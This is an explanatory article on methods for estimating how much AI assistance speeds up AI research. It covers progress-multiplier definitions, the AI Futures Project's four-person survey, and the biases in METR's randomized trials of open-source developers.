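# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research: the methods and their biases

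## What a progress multiplier is and why it cannot be observed directly

An AI R&D progress multiplier is how fast AI software improves when researchers use AI, divided by how fast it would improve if they didn't. A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a multiplier of 2 means a company makes a year's worth of unassisted progress in six months. Forecasters want to know the multiplier because better AI helps people find better algorithms, which yield better AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats a twofold acceleration of AI progress as a threshold when it assesses the risks of automated research.

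Whether such a loop could sustain itself depends on how much each pass returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is about 9%, based on the productivity gains that engineers report. Judging whether the loop could sustain itself therefore requires measuring how much AI helps researchers, which is hard to do.

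### The definition

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the multiplier through a thought experiment. It compares two versions of the leading AI company, neither of which may add much computing power. Researchers in the first use AI as they please to speed up algorithmic progress, while those in the second may not use any post-2024 AI. The multiplier is the number of weeks the second version needs to make as much algorithmic progress as the first makes in one week. If it needs five weeks, the multiplier is 5.

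Algorithmic progress means getting better at turning computing power ("compute") into capable AI. Part of it shows up as algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In their example, better methods between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match the text-prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. The word "algorithmic" may be slightly misleading, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the gain comes from better training data. Kokotajlo and Lifland stress that new methods can also reach abilities that older ones might not reach with any amount of compute, which is harder to measure.

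Researchers find these improvements mostly by experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which people choose ideas, design experiments (writing code and preparing data), run them, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Running the experiments takes experimental compute, meaning chips used to train and test trial models rather than to train the model a company releases or to serve its customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. A programmer who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the chips to run it.

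The definition needs a qualification, which Kokotajlo and Lifland give in an appendix and call inelegant. The company without AI may still use AI in what they call a "static role". It can generate training data with a model or run experiments on one, because that is part of how modern AI is made, but it may not use AI to choose, design or carry out experiments. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Training a reasoning model takes a great deal of AI-generated data and AI grading, some of which replaces work that staff would otherwise have done, and it is not obvious which of these uses count as static.

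They also assume that the hypothetical company without AI has the staff and chips that past growth trends would have given it, whatever the real company does. Otherwise, if a firm dismissed researchers whom AI had made redundant, the hypothetical company would lose them too and progress more slowly, and the multiplier would jump even though the AI had not changed. The definitions also leave out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as the easy ones run out, by comparing the two companies' speeds at the same stage of research.

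A progress multiplier applies to a growth rate, so its effect compounds. Suppose a company's efficiency would triple in a year without AI. With a multiplier of 2, the company makes two years' worth of that progress in one, and efficiency rises ninefold, not sixfold. With a multiplier of 1.24, it rises about 3.9-fold.

### Task speedup, researcher uplift and progress multiplier

People often quote one of three different quantities as if it were another.

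- Task speedup is the time a given task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI.
- Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total effective output, over everything that person does, thinking and meetings included.
- The progress multiplier concerns the pace of software improvement in the whole company, with compute held equal.

Consider a researcher who spends 40% of the week on coding tasks that AI now makes five times faster, and the rest on work that AI does not touch. The task speedup is 5. The old week's work now takes 0.6 of a week for the untouched part and 0.4/5 = 0.08 for the coding, 0.68 in all, so output per week rises by

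1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1.47.

In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, uplift is 1/((1 − f) + f/s), a formula known as Amdahl's law. The work that AI doesn't speed up limits uplift. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the researcher would still need the other 60% of the week, so uplift could not exceed 1.67.

Kokotajlo and Lifland object to the formula's assumption that researchers will keep needing every kind of work in the old proportions. In their counterexample, running experiments takes half of everyone's time and AI does not speed it up, but AI picks much better experiments. Progress could then more than double, which the formula seems to rule out. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because researchers can change their mix of work and will shift towards whatever AI has made quicker. But that shift can also make the formula overestimate progress. Someone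 who uses AI to do a day's work in an hour may be doing a job they would never have spent a day on. For work that people took on only because AI made it quicker, speed uplift (time saved on the tasks people now do) is larger than value uplift (the rise in the worth of what they produce).

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is a Claude model from April 2026, and Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation), Ryan Greenblatt asks how many times faster a company's employees would have to do everything, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is now. He calls this speedup serial labour acceleration, and it is much the same as what Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls researcher uplift. Greenblatt distinguishes it from the number of extra staff that would be as useful as having AI. Doubling the number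 of staff helps less than doubling everyone's speed, because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones. He also distinguishes it from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. A company asked how much more productive AI has made it could therefore truthfully give three quite different answers.

Getting from uplift to the progress multiplier takes one more step, because labour is only one of the things that research consumes. Greenblatt's rough rule is

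progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour stands for the speed of the staff and compute for experimental compute, both relative to the world without AI. The exponents add up to 1, so if staff and chips both became X times faster, research would too. In the definition of the multiplier compute is equal in both worlds, so its term is 1 and drops out. For the researcher in the example, supposing that all of the company's staff gain as much, the multiplier is 1.47^0.55, or about 1.24. A fivefold task speedup has shrunk to a 24% gain in the speed of software progress.

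Greenblatt also estimates the effect on AI progress as a whole. He attributes about two thirds of that progress to better algorithms and one third to growth in training compute, which AI assistance does not affect. A multiplier of 1.24 on algorithmic progress therefore gives (2/3 × 1.24) + 1/3, or about 1.16 overall. Many published figures are overall multipliers like this one. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that a 1.6-fold rise in labour productivity speeds up AI progress about 1.2 times. Under Greenblatt's rule, the same rise gives a progress multiplier of 1.3, but that figure covers only algorithms. Converted to overall progress, it is also about 1.2, so the two estimates agree.

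### How much depends on the exponents

Greenblatt presents the 0.55 as a judgement. He also calls 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. He trusts the form of the rule only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The choice of values affects the multipliers calculated from his rule more when the uplift is larger.

| Researcher uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
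|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 |
| Uplift that would give a multiplier of 2 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

When the uplift is small, the exponent has little effect on the progress multiplier. But if a company's staff become four times as productive, whether its software progress doubles depends entirely on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

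One way to estimate the labour exponent is to ask researchers how much they would slow down with less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland report an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that a tenth of their compute would leave them working at 0.6 of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 0.4 for frontier researchers, who depend more on compute. In a rule of Greenblatt's form, 0.6 implies a labour exponent of about 0.78, and 0.4 implies about 0.6, which is close to his. But the median respondent also expected to work only 1.18 times faster with ten times more compute, which implies a labour exponent above 0.9. The poll's answers for less and more compute imply different exponents, which suggests that no single exponent fits. Some economic models of research therefore let the ease of substitution between inputs vary.

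Kokotajlo and Lifland used the 0.4 to ask what would happen if everyone at a company worked thirty times faster. Each person would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own sped-up time. They put the resulting drag at 22%, for a gain of about sevenfold. (Their formula, worked through, comes to 26% and nearly eightfold; the slip is small beside the uncertainty in a poll of six.)

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the exponents from spending. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the last dollar on salaries buys as much progress as the last dollar on chips, because otherwise it would move money from one to the other. If returns to scale are also constant, the exponent on each input equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers'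 salaries. Taken at face value, this gives a labour exponent of one third, which would turn the 1.47 in the example into a multiplier of 1.14. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the cost of developing particular models is not a company's whole research budget, and companies in a race may not spend efficiently. Even if they don't, their spending shares would still reflect what they believe staff and chips are worth, which is probably better evidence than a poll.

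Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their best-known figure, a multiplier of 5 for an AI that codes better than any human at the company, without a rule of this kind. They suppose that such an AI would make coding about 100 times faster, then ask what a company could do if it got code almost instantly but experiments still took as long as before. It could put all its chips on the most urgent project, since new code would be ready the moment an experiment ended (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It could also find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they wasted a run (1.2 to 2), and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). They subtract a little because copies of one AI share its blind spots. The product comes to 5.8, which they round down to 5 and call a guess. Most of these gains come from learning more from each chip-hour, which the time-saving formula leaves out. In an earlier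 post, *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, Greenblatt got 5.5 for a 60-fold engineering speedup with constants he described as charitable, but he expected a multiplier nearer 3.5 from the engineering alone.

### Faster than what

"Without AI" can mean without any AI or only without AI newer than some date. *Takeoff Forecast* excludes models from after 2024, so its baseline includes the chatbots and code completion of 2023. The AI Futures Project's small survey of late 2024 used a cutoff of 2022. In Greenblatt's indifference question, the baseline is either no AI at all or only AI from 2020. A company that has just trained a new model may be more interested in how much it improves on the previous one.

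The gap between these baselines can be as large as the effect. In replies under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 had given Anthropic's staff an uplift of about 1.3, and Mythos about 1.55, both relative to no AI. By his rule, the progress multiplier with Mythos is then about 1.27 relative to no AI and 1.10 relative to Opus 4.5. A commenter in that discussion quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February 2026 that coding models gave a "total factor" speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months before. He did not give a baseline or say whether the total included the growth of training compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 20% speedup corresponds to an uplift of about 1.4 if the total excluded compute growth and about 1.6 if it included it.

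Past progress can also serve as a baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as 2018–2024 did. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). This baseline was observed, but a threefold acceleration could come from more money, chips and researchers as much as from AI, so the comparison does not isolate AI's contribution.

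### The missing half of the ratio

No company has its staff stop using AI for a year to measure progress without it. No comparable firm can serve as a control either, because the leading developers all use AI. Some experimenters have withheld AI from particular people or tasks, but that yields a task speedup or at best an uplift. The denominator of the progress multiplier is progress without AI, which researchers still have to imagine or model.

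Comparing the pace of progress before and after AI assistance became common doesn't isolate AI's effect, because much else changed too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025 and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold a year. Growth in compute can also be mistaken for software progress. Some inventions, such as the transformer architecture, help a lot in large training runs but only slightly in small ones, so adding chips can increase the gains from old ideas and make them look like new progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) covers this problem and the lack of an agreed measure of software quality.

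The numerator is also uncertain. For the whole process of making a model, from first training to final tuning, Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3.5-fold efficiency growth a year and another of tenfold. The corresponding exponential growth rates differ by a factor of 1.8, so a multiplier of 1.24 would be too small to detect.

Estimates of the multiplier therefore rest on indirect evidence, which has three recurring problems. The first is self-report error. In a 2025 METR trial, according to Kwa, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The second is that people mistake the speedup on particular tasks for an overall speedup, which also pushes estimates up. Someone who has just received a powerful new model remembers the tasks it transformed and has not yet noticed the ones that now limit progress. The third is delay,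 which pushes estimates down. Researchers can take a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change has improved a model at all, and longer to build it into a release, so today's benchmark scores reflect the help that researchers had some time ago. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic attributing the jump in capability that came with Mythos to human research from a period when only weaker models were available. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that any effect of Mythos on Anthropic's own research would show up only some months later.

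## The AI Futures Project's survey of four laboratory researchers, late 2024

The simplest way to estimate progress without AI is a counterfactual survey, which asks researchers to imagine it. In late 2024 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, surveyed only four researchers at frontier companies (those that build the most capable models). They put the progress multiplier for their whole company at about 1.1 to 1.2, with a reported median of 1.15. But the scenario's website gave 1.05 for December 2024, and Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, defended the lower number in a public exchange the following spring.

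### Interviews before the survey

Earlier interviewers had asked mostly about the future. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about their daily work and how much of it AI might take over. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two thought agents would soon implement whole experiments from a plain description, which could cover half or more of their work, judging by how they spent their time. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

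Five of the eight suggested measuring how much AI tools raise researchers' productivity, and the two pessimists urged this most strongly. Owen proposed measuring this on small research projects to set a baseline for detecting later acceleration. He also warned that automating tasks might not speed up projects proportionally, because compute could run short and additional output on today's tasks could have diminishing value. For instance, high-level planning took little of his participants' time but was crucial to a project's productivity.

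Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, their estimates of the resulting speedup in AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. The interviewers also asked how much each separate mechanism would contribute, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs. Multiplied together, those answers had a geometric mean of 14. The same people's estimates therefore differed almost threefold depending on whether the interviewers asked about the total speedup or about each mechanism separately. Other surveys of this kind are subject to at least this sort of error.

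### The question and the answers

The AI Futures Project's number came from an optional question about the current multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance, compared with having no AI from after 2022. The rest of the form was largely about how much better the best researchers are than ordinary ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a survey on that subject, run between November 2024 and March 2025. Eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered its main question. The four researchers were probably members of this group who also answered the optional question.

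Lifland later listed five answers: 1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. Most had arrived in November. The lowest came last, from someone who had left frontier research. The 2 probably came from a researcher who had spoken to the project separately and with whom Lifland disagreed. The median is 1.2 with all five answers, about 1.18 without the 2, and 1.25 without the lowest. No four of the answers have a median of exactly 1.15, but the discrepancy is trivial compared with the spread of the answers.

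Four answers can give some evidence of what frontier researchers believed, but these came from friends of the project's authors, who may share some of their outlook. If the four had been drawn at random, there would be an 87.5% chance that the median view of all such researchers lay between the lowest and highest answers (each answer has an even chance of falling on either side of the median, and the interval misses it only if all four fall on the same side). That interval runs from about 1.05 to 1.3 without the one extra conversation that extended the range to 2.

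A larger sample would narrow the interval around the researchers' estimates but would not show that they were right. The question concerned the whole company, and researchers see far more of their own work than of everyone else's. METR (2026), which has since surveyed 349 technical workers, advises defining the quantity carefully and surveying managers or people who study productivity in preference to individual staff. The AI Futures Project's survey shows only that, in late 2024, most of the four researchers thought AI was speeding up their company's research by much less than a factor of two.

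### Why the published figure was lower

The exchange began when a commenter complained that the website's figures were too low. They rose from 1.05 in December 2024 to 1.13 in April 2025, and the scenario projected 1.21 for August and 1.30 for December. The commenter thought the true figure in spring 2025 was nearer 2. He cited a researcher with a physics background, who claimed to work two to ten times faster and to take on projects she would otherwise have skipped, and the head of an 80-person engineering company, who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck. Lifland replied by citing the survey, and the commenter pointed out that its figure was higher than the published one.

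Lifland's estimate was lower mainly because progress depends on compute and data as well as labour. He thought that even researchers who know this adjust for it too little, especially when they fill in a form with nobody to talk it through with. At least two respondents' answers to other questions suggested that they did not distinguish a labour speedup from a speedup in overall progress.

The commenter accepted that some discount was due but thought this one was too large. Going from 1.2 to 1.05 removes three quarters of the gain, and he doubted that the right reduction was more than half. Lifland answered that the comparison should be between exponents, by finding what power of 1.05 gives 1.2. That power is about 3.7, which under Greenblatt's rule means a labour exponent of 1/3.7, or 0.27, slightly below the lowest value Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible. Starting from the reported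 median of 1.15, the exponent would have to be 0.35. With Greenblatt's preferred exponent of 0.55, a labour speedup of 1.2 becomes a multiplier of 1.11, and 1.15 becomes 1.08.

Even those figures rest on the assumption that every respondent reported a pure labour speedup. The commenter objected that some may already have made the correction, in which case the exponent should not be applied and one need only estimate how far their correction fell short. This seems right. The geometric mean of the four lower answers is about 1.18. If all four people reported a pure labour speedup, an exponent of 0.55 reduces it to 1.09. If only two did, it comes to about 1.14. Lifland's argument therefore justifies a figure below the survey's, but not one as low as 1.05 unless labour counts for much less than Greenblatt supposes.

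Different baselines could explain part of the remaining gap. Lifland noticed during the exchange that the survey compared the present with a world without post-2022 AI, while the website's panel was supposed to exclude only post-2023 AI. Models from 2023 therefore counted as AI help in the survey but as part of the baseline on the website, which lowers the website's number. Lifland doubted that this changed the answers much, because he did not think those models were particularly useful. The commenter asked why the project did not compare with no AI at all, which he expected most readers to assume. Lifland replied that people find it easier to compare with the recent past.

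The commenter also asked how 1.2 had become 1.05, and whether the project had fixed the correction in advance. Lifland was not sure of the process. He guessed that he and his colleagues had estimated the website's numbers mostly independently, perhaps checking them against the survey, and had given weight to their own views because they had thought about the question longer than the respondents had. He called the early numbers rough best guesses.

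The 1.05 is therefore the forecasters' own estimate, which a survey of four people did little to constrain. Anyone who started from the same answers but assumed a higher labour exponent would publish a higher number, so a corrected figure depends as much on the beliefs of the person correcting it as on the respondents' answers. The survey also cannot serve as independent support for the forecast, because the forecasters adjusted its result using the same beliefs that produced the forecast.

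Lifland suggested improving the survey by asking respondents to explain how they converted their estimates about labour into estimates about progress, and counting only answers that show a good understanding. That would remove some confusion, but it would also let the surveyor decide which adjustments are reasonable. It may be cleaner to ask people only about labour, which they can observe, and then convert their answers into progress with a published exponent that readers can dispute.

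### The rerun that did not appear

The commenter proposed running the survey again and offered an even bet that the result would be at least 0.2 higher than the website's 1.13. Lifland declined because he thought the median response would be about 1.33, though he still thought such answers were overestimates. He had no plans to repeat the survey but shared the form so that others could.

He also predicted that people outside frontier laboratories would generally report higher speedups, because their work depends less on compute, more often starts from scratch and sometimes needs less expertise. He would give by far the most weight to frontier researchers. The commenter agreed. If the prediction is right, circulating the form widely would enlarge the sample but also raise the result through a selection effect (an error that arises when the people measured differ systematically from those left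 out). Testing the prediction would require asking both groups the same question.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the survey. In January 2026 Lifland invited readers of the AI Futures Project's blog to forecast uplift for the coming year, along with benchmark scores and revenues, but he asked for predictions rather than reports of what they were currently experiencing. The project's later estimates use other people's measurements.

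### Uplift in the project's 2026 forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo first revised their estimate of the early-2025 multiplier downward. They wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that their figure for the end of 2025 was now about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year. Their main new evidence was the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial of open-source developers, which bears only indirectly on the multiplier inside a laboratory. Lifland's critic, by contrast, had thought the original figure too low.

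They also mentioned an Anthropic staff survey with a median coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up coding) of 2, and cautioned that this implies much less than a doubling of software progress. For the researcher in the earlier example, who spends 40% of the week on coding, doubling coding speed gives an overall uplift of 1.25. With a labour exponent of 0.55, that is a progress multiplier of 1.13. The scenario had depicted a multiplier of 1.9 by the end of 2026.

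The project did not yet base its forecasts on uplift. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The reasons the project gave concerned METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In a discussion of the update, a member of the project wrote that a solid trend in coding uplift would be a significantly better guide.

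By its next update, the AI Futures Project had come to prefer coding uplift as its method. The project assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table gives the wait for other present uplifts, with the Automated Coder's uplift held at 20.

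| Present coding uplift | Wait if the gain doubles every 5 months | Wait if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 9 months |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a later METR study, as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is the geometric mean from Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey. He also draws on Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour, which is already above the gain that one of Owen's participants had called extremely optimistic. Kokotajlo used his judgement to choose 2 from between these figures and to set the five months, which he lengthened partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The full model is more elaborate, but the project found it gives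 similar results.

To estimate the doubling time, the project compares two Anthropic surveys, which put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. If these figures are taken literally, the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Adjusting for Mythos being ahead of the usual capabilities trend lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. The project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would distort the trend only if the overestimate had grown significantly.

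The argument holds up fairly well for the rate of growth. If staff reported the square of their true uplift, their overestimate would grow as the tools improved. The true figures would then be 1.12 and 2, not 1.25 and 4, but the gain would still have doubled about three times instead of 3.6. Bias matters more for the starting level, because a true uplift of 2 instead of 4 delays the milestone by about eight months at Kokotajlo's pace. The two surveys also differ in ways that a constant bias does not account for. The 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can raise.

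## METR's trials of developers working with and without AI tools

People who answer a counterfactual survey have to imagine working without AI, and the AI Futures Project could only guess how far its respondents misjudged the difference AI made. An uplift trial measures that difference by choosing at random which people or tasks may use AI, timing the work and comparing the averages. Without random assignment, developers would keep AI for the tasks it suits, so the work done with and without it would differ from the start. METR has run two such trials on developers of open-source software. In the first, in early 2025, developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. In the second, which began in August 2025, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR called its own data unreliable.

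### How the first trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues designed the first trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), to avoid two weaknesses of earlier experiments. Some experiments used artificial tasks. In one, AI gave developers a 56% speedup in writing a basic web server, but the model's training data probably included many similar programs. Others tracked real work but measured output, such as lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

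METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and where possible split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, METR tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.

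On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI chat and agents, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. METR fixed the list of tasks before randomizing, so developers could not make AI look better by splitting one task into several. They could still do more or less within a task, and they wrote about 47% more code per forecast hour when they had AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

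Developers worked through their tasks in any order and usually recorded their screens. After finishing each one, they submitted the code for another contributor to review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported how long they had actively worked before and after the review, excluding time spent waiting for a reviewer. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

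To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues used the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Logarithms turn proportional changes into additive ones, so exp(β) − 1 is the percentage change in completion time due to AI. The forecast stands in for difficulty. It correlated fairly well with the time actually taken (about 0.6), and since developers gave it before the coin toss, the toss could not influence it. Including it made a large difference. By chance, the tasks on which developers could use AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. A plain comparison of averages shows AI adding 34% to completion time, while the equation gives 19%.

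### Slower, and sure of the opposite

In the main result, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, although METR had described the design to them in detail. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted a cut of 38%.

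A task that would take 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but developers thought it had taken 80, a gap of about 40 percentage points. They estimated a speedup of 1.25, but the measured speedup was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5.

This gap is better established than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, so AI may have made hardly any difference to how long tasks took. But even if the true effect were a 2% slowdown, the developers' estimate would be off by 22 points. Dividing every self-reported speedup by 1.5 would still be a mistake, because that figure comes from 16 people's answers to one exit survey question about the tools of one spring. People may also adjust their answers once they know about the gap, which METR suspects is why its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in its 2026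 survey.

Developers judged how AI's effect would differ between tasks better than they judged its overall size. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest gains, and the slowdown grew as the forecast gain shrank. Self-reports may therefore be more useful for identifying which work AI helps with than for measuring how much it helps. The AI Futures Project relies on a similar idea when it takes a growth rate from Anthropic's staff surveys but discounts the reported level.

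The slowdown is surprising because developers were free not to use AI. If they had judked correctly when it would help, they should have been, at worst, about as fast as without it. Becker and colleagues think developers kept using it because they were too optimistic about how much it helped. Comfort may be another reason, since some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. In the 84 hours of screen recordings that METR analysed in detail, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking output, waiting, and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

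Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Besides over-optimism, these were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the unreliability of AI output, and the developers' unwritten knowledge, which the AI lacked. Most of these would matter less in a small new project or an unfamiliar codebase, where Becker and colleagues think AI could well have given a substantial speedup.

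Most checks on the measurements still showed a slowdown. On the tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% measured by video length and 24% by the developers' own time reports. Among developers who completed every task METR assigned them, it was 21%. The sample of 16 developers was too small to answer finer questions, such as whether experience with Cursor helps. The only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of it seemed to have a speedup of about 25%. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their experience and belonged in the same group, which reduced the group's speedup to about zero.

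A single trial also gives little evidence about what a different set of developers and projects would have shown. An independent Bayesian reanalysis estimated this uncertainty by treating the trial as one of a family of possible trials, each with a somewhat different true effect. One trial cannot show how much such effects vary, so the reanalysis took the variation from collections of randomised trials in medicine and economics. The estimate for METR's own trial shrank by only one or two percentage points, but the average effect across the whole family was much less certain. Depending on the assumptions, its 95% range ran from 29% less time to 70% more, or from 55% less to 193% more, and the probability that AI slowed developers on average was between 66% and 79%. Nearly all of that width comes from the variation taken from other fields, but the calculation is still a good reason not to treat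 METR's +19% as a fact about developers in general.

### The second trial

METR (2026) reported on the follow-up in February 2026, with data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The design was the same, but METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

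AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). These figures correspond to task speedups of 1.22 and 1.04. Kokotajlo treats the second as a rough lower bound in his forecasts.

Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI helped. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the change from +19% in the first trial to −18% is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is a little over twice its standard error. But the 10 developers who came back may differ from the 6 who did not.

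The new developers seem to have gained less from AI than the returning developers did, even though they worked on smaller and newer projects. If familiarity and large, old codebases explained the slowdown in the first trial, the new developers should have gained more. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be noise, but it could also come from the problem that led METR to distrust the data.

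The problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. During 2025 many of them took up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks from written instructions. A growing share refused to join or stay in a trial that would make them do half their work without AI, so METR lost the developers who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

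METR had seen a hint of this after the first trial, when one participant said they would be unlikely to join another because they did not want to give up AI on half their tasks. METR attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI, though it thinks the lower pay also contributed.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers drop tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it is. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they used agents, because they often did something unrelated while the agent ran. A developer who records the full hour an agent took, but spent most of it on other work, makes AI look slower than it was. Some also said that the quality of their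 finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

### How withholding tasks biases the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes each and the other two take 20. AI therefore cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 800, a reduction of 20%. But the developer doesn't want to risk having to do the last two without AI, and submits only the first eight to the trial. On those, AI cuts the total from 800 minutes to 760, a reduction of 5%. The trial's estimate is a quarter of the true figure, even though it assigns tasks at random and measures every time accurately.

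Refusal to take part has the same effect. Suppose a colleague declines to join who has the same amount of work and would finish all of it in half the time with AI. The true reduction for the two of them together is 35%, but the trial still records 5%.

METR's averaging method can introduce an error in the other direction. The equation from the first trial averages proportional changes and gives every task equal weight, so a task that AI makes five times faster counts as a very large gain even if it saves only a few minutes. For all ten tasks in the example, the equation would give a reduction of about 30%, although the total time fell by 20%. It is accurate if AI changes the time for every task by roughly the same proportion, but it overstates the time saved if AI helps a great deal on a few tasks and barely on the rest.

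The possible error in METR's estimate for new developers depends on how much work is missing and how well AI does that work. The table assumes the −4% is right for the tasks those developers submitted and shows what the speedup across all tasks would then be.

| Share of unaided working time withheld | AI makes withheld tasks 2× faster | AI makes withheld tasks 10× faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.14 |
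| 30% | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 1.89 |

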